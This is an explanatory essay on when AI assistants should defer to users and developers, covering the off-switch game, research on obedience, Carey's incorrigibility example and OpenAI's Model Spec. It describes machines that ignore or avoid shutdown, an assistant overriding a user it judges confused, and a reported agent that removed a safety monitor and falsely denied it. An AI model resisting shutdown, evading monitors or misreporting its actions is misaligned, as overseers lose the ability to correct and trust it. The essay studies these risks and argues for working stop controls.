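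If the man is buying a house and has to pay by noon, he could lose it because of a 24-hour hold, so a member of staff should be able to release the money that night after talking to him. Typing "I've checked, send it" shouldn't be enough to end the hold early, since a fraudster on the phone could tell him to type that. If no staff are available in the evening, the assistant mustn't promise a review, and he should know before he agrees to the rule that he may have to wait.

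If he has named his sister as a contact, the assistant can suggest that he talk to her. It has little reason to message her itself during the first day, because the money is safe and he may not want her to know what he is spending. If he has agreed that it can contact her when he doesn't respond, it might do so after the hold ends, provided the payment isn't going to her.

When the 24 hours are up and he says yes, the assistant should normally send the money, even if doubts remain. Renewing the hold every evening would block the payment indefinitely, when he agreed only to a delay. If a reviewer has found strong evidence of fraud, such as a warning from the bank about that account, the company can refuse to make the payment. It should tell him why and leave him free to take the matter up with his bank.

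The value of such a rule depends on how well it picks out risky payments. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 20 held payments is fraudulent, each payment is for £9,500, and the hold prevents half of the frauds. The rule then saves an average of £237.50 per held payment, and is worthwhile if the delay costs each legitimate payer less than £250. If only one held payment in 200 is fraudulent, the figure falls to about £24, and a day's wait could easily cost a builder's customer more than that. The developer would need to count both the legitimate payments the rule delays and the frauds it stops to know which case applies to its users.

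## Corrigibility toward a user who may be mistaken

When the 24-hour hold on the man's payment to his builder ends, he decides whether to send the money, even if his assistant still has doubts. An assistant designed only to get him the best outcome might not let him decide, because it would defer to him only while it expected his judgment to be better than its own. Researchers have found that whether such a machine lets a person stop it depends heavily on how often it expects that person to be wrong.

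### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to keep people from switching it off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, looks for a design without this incentive. It describes a robot that has thought of an action but doesn't know how much good it would do the person it works for. The robot can act at once without asking her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to allow the action or switch it off.

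The action has value *U* to her, which may be positive or negative, and switching the robot off has value zero. The robot doesn't know *U*, though she does, and its only aim is to do what is best for her.

If she is perfectly rational, she allows the action exactly when *U* is positive. Waiting therefore gives her *U* when *U* is positive and zero otherwise, which is max(*U*, 0). That amount is never less than *U* and never less than zero, so its average can't be lower than the average of either:

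E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The left side is what the robot can expect from waiting, and the right side is the best it can do without her. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A perfectly rational user allows the action only when it is good, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. This is 4 more than acting at once because she prevents the losses.

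This robot defers because it is unsure what she wants and trusts her to know, not because it has a built-in rule of obedience. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it may stop deferring if it has another way to find out. It might then disable the switch, learn what she wants and decide alone. An assistant that can read a user's bank records and old messages is in much the same position.

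### A user who makes mistakes

Now suppose the user gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. The expected value of waiting for her answer is 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*. At *e* = 0.4 this equals 2, the same as acting at once. If the assistant thinks her error rate is higher than 0.4, then by its own estimate it does better to act without her.

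An assistant built this way could therefore stop being corrigible if it came to believe that its user had lost capacity, even if she had not changed. The belief also changes how the assistant interprets her messages. If it thinks she is wrong 10 per cent of the time, her "stop" lowers the probability that the action is good from 60 to 14 per cent. If it thinks she answers at random, the probability stays at 60 per cent. If it thinks she is wrong 70 per cent of the time, "stop" raises the probability to 78 per cent, so the assistant treats her objection as a reason to continue.

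Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that machines should sometimes discount a person's orders. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool on her own. They think it would be irresponsible to show her a big red off switch, because the car's task is clear and she couldn't judge whether it was driving properly. This argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

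In their own model, the error rate is not fixed, and the person errs mostly when little is at stake. She allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where *U* is the action's value to her and β measures how unreliable she is. Someone who gets a decision worth 10 wrong a tenth of the time would get a decision worth 1 wrong about 45 per cent of the time. This may suit a busy adult, but it fits dementia badly. A person with dementia may choose well at the local shop and make a serious mistake over the sale of her house.

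If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(*C*)

Here π′ is how quickly the probability that she allows the action rises as the action gets better for her, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her knowledge, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the robot's expected loss if she overruled it at random. A designer could make the robot defer more by making it less certain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes it less useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the normal distribution and this model of error as unrealistic in most cases. It solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends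 on only five statistics.

### What it costs to misjudge the user

An assistant can only estimate how often a user is wrong, and even doctors who meet a patient often disagree about capacity in borderline cases. The table shows the loss from a wrong estimate, using the same action as before.

| True error rate | Value of deferring | Value of acting without her | Cost of the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
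| 0.1 | 5 | 2 | 3, if the assistant overrides her |
| 0.3 | 3 | 2 | 1, if the assistant overrides her |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1, if the assistant defers |
| 0.7 | −1 | 2 | 3, if the assistant defers |

Overriding a user whose error rate is 0.1 does three times as much harm as deferring to one whose rate is 0.5. If these were the only two kinds of user, the assistant should override only when it was more than 75 per cent sure that the user's error rate was 0.5. This resembles a presumption of capacity, since doubt alone isn't enough to justify overriding her.

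But the result depends on which rows we compare. With error rates of 0.3 and 0.7, deferring wrongly is the worse mistake, and the assistant should override once it is 25 per cent sure. We have some reason to prefer the first comparison, because a person too confused to follow the question would presumably answer at random, which gives an error rate of 0.5. She would be wrong 70 per cent of the time only if something pushed her towards the wrong answer, such as a fraudster on the phone or a delusion.

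The assistant's confidence also affects whether it defers. If it thinks the action has a 90 per cent chance of being good, acting is worth 8 and deferring is worth 9 − 10*e*, so it defers only to users who err less than a tenth of the time. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, an assistant that favours acting defers only if it thinks the user is less likely to be wrong than it is. A highly capable assistant will seldom think that, so the game can't justify a presumption of capacity on its own.

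A better justification is that people have an interest in making their own decisions, which the game leaves out because *U* measures only how things turn out. If we subtract just 1 point for taking the decision away from the user, acting without her is worth 1 instead of 2, and the threshold in the original example rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The assistant would then defer to anyone who did better than chance. Most adults also have capacity, so a low error rate is a sensible starting assumption.

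The robot in the game also has very few moves. An assistant that doubts a user's answer can wait and ask her later, or explain the decision to her, and either can be better than overriding her. Suppose the user's error rate tonight is 0.5 because she is feverish, but tomorrow it will be 0.1, and a day's delay reduces the value of the outcome by 1. Waiting until tomorrow to ask her is worth 5 − 1 = 4, compared with 2 for acting now and 1 for accepting tonight's answer. Explaining the decision can help in the same way. If she is about to make a mistake because she hasn't seen an email that the assistant has read, showing it to her may bring her error rate down to 0.2, and deferring to her is then worth 4.

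### When obedience loses value

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and learns from them what the person wants. It proves that complete obedience is the best policy only if the person is perfectly rational. If she isn't, a robot with an accurate model of her can do better by sometimes disobeying. The less rational she is, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but it also learns more slowly because her orders reveal less about what she wants.

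The effect of misjudging a user's rationality depends on how the robot learns her preferences. One version combines her orders with a prior, a set of beliefs about what people usually want. If it thinks she is nearly random, the prior outweighs her orders. Another version ignores the prior and looks for the preferences that best explain her orders (the maximum likelihood estimate). Milli and colleagues proved that misjudging her rationality doesn't change what this second robot does, because the error makes all her preferences look stronger or weaker by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

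The second robot's mathematics therefore includes something like a presumption of capacity, because deciding that she is confused gives the robot no new reason to disobey her. It is also at least as likely to follow her first order as any other robot of this kind. But the proof covers only people whose errors are random and become rarer as the stakes rise, so it does not apply to a man deceived by a fraudster.

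Robots do worse when their model leaves out something the person values. In simulations with ten actions and ten features that might matter to the person, a robot that was missing features disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than one that obeyed every order. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it needed to but still did well. If an assistant's model of a good life covers health and money but leaves out religion, it will count a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion as an error. The assistant sees that she disagrees with it but never directly observes how often she is wrong.

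Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot obey every order for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and work out whether it would have chosen to follow them anyway. If it often wouldn't have, its model of the person giving the orders is probably missing something, and it should go on obeying. An assistant could apply the same idea to a user it has known for months. If it regularly failed to predict her choices when she was well, it has little basis for calling today's choice a mistake. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

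*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that even when the user is perfectly rational, an assistant that infers goals from actions can't become certain of a goal if the same action would also serve another one. Suppose a user writes "stop". If she wants to cancel for good, only "stop" will do. If she wants a short break, "stop" and "hold on" would do equally well. An assistant that started out treating the two goals as equally likely should now put the chance that she wants to cancel at two in three, and can find out which she wants by asking.

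### How a wrong model undoes deference

The robot in the off-switch game may be unsure what a person wants, but it is right about how to learn from her. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens when a programming error makes it wrong. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.)

In Carey's example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. One machine in ten has a sign error that makes it value the −50 outcome at +54. A faulty machine therefore values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both better than 1, and takes it whatever the human orders. The disaster happens in 5 per cent of cases, an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the gains in the other cases can offset.

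Adding an off switch doesn't help if the machine decides for itself whether to obey it. The faulty machine is sure that continuing is better, so it ignores the order. Carey then hard-coded the machine to shut down when told to. The human can now order the safe action and then a shutdown, which gains 1 if the machine works and loses nothing if it is faulty, for an average of 0.9.

Even this fails if the machine can find a way to avoid the switch. A large reward for shutting down makes the working machines shut down too, so no work gets done. A reward equal to what the machine would have earned by continuing works only if avoiding the switch leaves it worse off. The faulty machine will avoid the switch if doing so benefits it even slightly.

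Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problem as a sign error. An assistant could have a wrong prior about a user's competence if, for example, it mistook her dialect for confusion and concluded that she answers at random. She could then write "stop" twenty times without changing its estimate of what she wants. If the assistant also treated repetition as a sign of confusion, each new objection would make it less likely to stop.

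For this reason, Carey argues that theorems about deference "are no substitute for a working shutdown button". The button should depend on a small, simple piece of software that developers can verify and that overrides everything else, and the system should have no incentive to remove it. For a user, the equivalent is a stop button that bypasses the model, so that it works regardless of how the model assesses her judgment.

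Carey's example contains a deliberate error, so it can't show how often real assistants have such faults. It also describes a machine that calculates expected rewards, whereas today's assistants are language models trained to follow instructions. They may accept correction, or fail to, for quite different reasons. But an assistant that reasons in words can still conclude, as the faulty machine did, that the user is confused and would want it to carry on.

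### Whether "stop" should count for more than "go"

A hard-wired stop control works for everyone, including people who are confused. This suggests a general rule that assistants should obey "stop" from almost anyone but ask more questions before obeying "go".

This rule doesn't follow from the off-switch game alone. In the original example, the assistant should obey "stop" only if the user's error rate is below 0.4, but should obey "go" if it is below 0.6. The threshold is lower for "stop" because the assistant already expects the action to do good. The result changes when we account for the effects of stopping. The table uses the same action, worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

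| Effect of stopping | Obey "stop" if the error rate is below | Obey "go" at once if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| The action can wait a day, at a cost of 1 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| The opportunity is lost | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| The opportunity is lost, and the interruption itself costs 5 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The first row assumes that everyone will know by the next day whether the action is good. The assistant should then stop when told to, even by a user who answers at random, and should check a "go" from a user who is right 85 per cent of the time. Many of an assistant's tasks fit this assumption, since a payment, a resignation letter or a camera order can usually wait a day.

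Refusing takes less understanding than authorising, and there are two other reasons to treat "stop" and "go" differently. Fraudsters usually want the user to say "go", so an assistant that checks "go" more carefully makes fraud harder. Obeying "stop" also protects the user from the assistant's mistakes, including misjudging her capacity.

But the third row gives the opposite rule, and an assistant can't always tell which row applies. Doing nothing feels neutral even when it means someone loses a flat or goes without a medicine, so a designer who adopts the rule may never count the harm. "Almost anyone" also includes people other than the user. A controlling husband who picks up his wife's phone could write "stop" to block the deposit on a flat she is trying to move to. A man who has asked his assistant to keep him off betting sites may write "stop blocking that site". This asks the assistant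 to remove a protection, so it should treat the message as a "go" even though it contains the word "stop".

A toddler alone in a self-driving car might be killed if she could halt it in the middle of a motorway, but with no control at all, she couldn't signal that she was choking or that her door had come open. The car could respond to her button by stopping at the next safe place and calling a parent. This would take her signal seriously without giving her a decision she can't make. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had reason to object to the big red switch, but their game doesn't include the option of a delayed stop. Doctors follow a similar principle when a patient withdraws consent during a procedure and they continue only to the nearest safe stopping point.

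Obeying a "stop" can also become more dangerous over time. Suppose a man becomes convinced that his electricity company is poisoning him, and tells his assistant to stop paying the bills. The next payment is due in three weeks. Stopping does him no harm yet, so the assistant should stop, tell him when the payment is due and what happens if he misses it, and ask again in a few days. If he still refuses when the company threatens to cut him off, the assistant shouldn't pay, even though it may be fairly sure that he is wrong.

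Paying might have the higher expected value, but that calculation leaves out whether the assistant has the authority to pay. The money is his, he has withdrawn his permission, and nobody with the power to decide for him has been involved. The assistant can tell him about help for people who can't or won't deal with their supplier, and suggest that he talk to his doctor or someone he trusts. It can also contact his sister about unpaid bills if he agreed to that in advance. In practice, the difference between the two words is partly about what the assistant is entitled to do. It needs the user's permission to act for him but not to do nothing, except where its own earlier steps have put him in danger.

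### How OpenAI ranks the company, the developer and the user

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by who gives them. The October 2026 version reorganised the document around five values but left the ranking essentially unchanged, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI's own rules still come before the instructions of developers (here, the businesses that build products on its models), which come before the user's. Only the Model Spec itself can set rules at the highest level, called root, and defaults are at the lowest. A user must explicitly override some defaults, while others, such as tone, can shift with the context.

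KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a section on human oversight. Under that section, the model should accept correction and shutdown, make its errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring. It should report signs that it or its oversight has gone wrong, and say when it disagrees with a decision. It may not get around a prohibition by delegating the work to another system.

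OpenAI is wary of paternalism towards users. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company defines supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz quotes a passage stating that a model undermines that agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If the model expects that a user might not stand by a request on reflection, it should check with her. In Mowshowitz's reading, it should warn people who are making a mistake and then let them make it.

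In terms of the off-switch game, OpenAI tells the model not to act on its own estimate of *U*, however confident it is. This avoids the game's worst consequence, which is that a confident model disobeys. KIberblick describes a related rule that inferred preferences may never override explicit instructions at the same level or above. For example, an assistant that has learned that a woman is normally careful with money couldn't cancel her order for an expensive holiday on that basis.

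The document's example of an agent that pays bills is similar to the case of the man with the builder. The agent normally pays automatically, but it asks first when the payee's bank details change. It can observe that the details have changed, so it can ask without judging the user's state of mind.

A warning helps only a person who can understand it, and the passages Mowshowitz quotes don't explain what the model should do for someone who can't. A user who understands the warning one day but not the next is a difficult case. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the document makes this gap more worrying, because he thinks many of its new examples have obvious answers and so fail to teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

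Writing about an earlier version of the Model Spec, Mowshowitz warned in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that whoever controls the highest-level rules could direct the whole system toward any objective. He also doubted that a rule-based approach would still work if models became much more capable. OpenAI has partly addressed the first concern with public commitments. In its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, it promised never to use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity, though users have to trust it to keep that promise.

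A written rule also doesn't ensure that models follow it. Constantin notes that a week before the new version appeared, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had removed a safety monitor and falsely denied it.

Giving developers' instructions priority over users' raises a more ordinary problem. In an April 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave developers broad latitude, trusting that those who restricted users too much would lose out to competitors. That is reasonable if users choose the product and can leave it, but much less convincing for a man with dementia whose son bought the assistant and chose its settings. The father may not know that another product would treat him better, and the paying customer is his son.

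### What an assistant owes to developers and to users

OpenAI's leaders wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that AI development must preserve both individual agency and humanity's control over its future. An assistant needs a different kind of deference for each.

An AI assistant should defer to its developer on safety because the assistant may be faulty. The developer can compare thousands of conversations, notice an error that no single user could see, and correct it everywhere. This deference shouldn't depend on the assistant's estimate of the developer's competence, because a faulty assistant might get that wrong too. For example, Carey's machine with the sign error would have judged its operators badly mistaken.

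An assistant should defer to a user's decisions about her own money, body or home because they are hers, even if she is not the better judge or the assistant expects her to regret the choice. Her authority covers only her own affairs, though, and doubts about her capacity can properly affect how the assistant responds, such as by justifying a question or a delay before it carries out an instruction to proceed. Similar doubts about the developer never justify resisting a shutdown.

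Neither argument gives the developer a general right to command the assistant. The safety argument supports letting the developer stop, inspect or retrain the assistant, but not obeying an order to move a user's savings into the company's own fund. An assistant can therefore apply the distinction between "stop" and "go" to its developer as well, by accepting a shutdown without arguing but refusing orders to harm a user.

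Deferring to the developer usually doesn't conflict with deferring to the user. When it does, simply ranking the developer over the user can give the wrong answer, because the ranking leaves out the reason for each instruction.

Suppose a company finds that its assistant has been sending some payments to the wrong accounts, and suspends all its transfers. A lucid user needs her deposit to arrive by noon and tells the assistant to send it anyway. The assistant should refuse even if it is confident that her payment is safe, because that confidence comes from the system the company has just found to be unreliable. It should tell her immediately that it can't make the transfer, so she has time to use her bank's app.

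A user tells a subscription service's assistant to cancel her renewal, but the company has instructed it not to cancel until she has rejected three discounts. The assistant should cancel the renewal, because the company's instruction serves no safety purpose and the user has withdrawn her permission to be charged. It could mention one discount, but it shouldn't require her to reject all three first.

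It is harder to decide who should control safeguards that protect only the user. A developer might require a 24-hour hold before any large payment to a new account, and a capable user might find it insulting. The developer has good reason to insist on the hold if it guards against the assistant's mistakes. But if it guards only against the user's own mistakes, she should be able to shorten it in advance, when nobody is pressing her for money. The developer can still keep a short minimum hold for everyone, because it can't tell from one message whether a fraudster is dictating the request to remove it.

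A painful conflict arises when shutting down an assistant would hurt a user who depends on it. Suppose a company plans to withdraw a model that reminds a woman living alone to take her heart medicine. If models could resist withdrawal whenever they judged that a user needed them, a model that was wrong about people's needs could resist every correction. The model should therefore accept the shutdown and tell the company that the woman relies on its reminders. The company has to arrange a replacement before it switches the model off, since neither she nor the model can be expected to do so.
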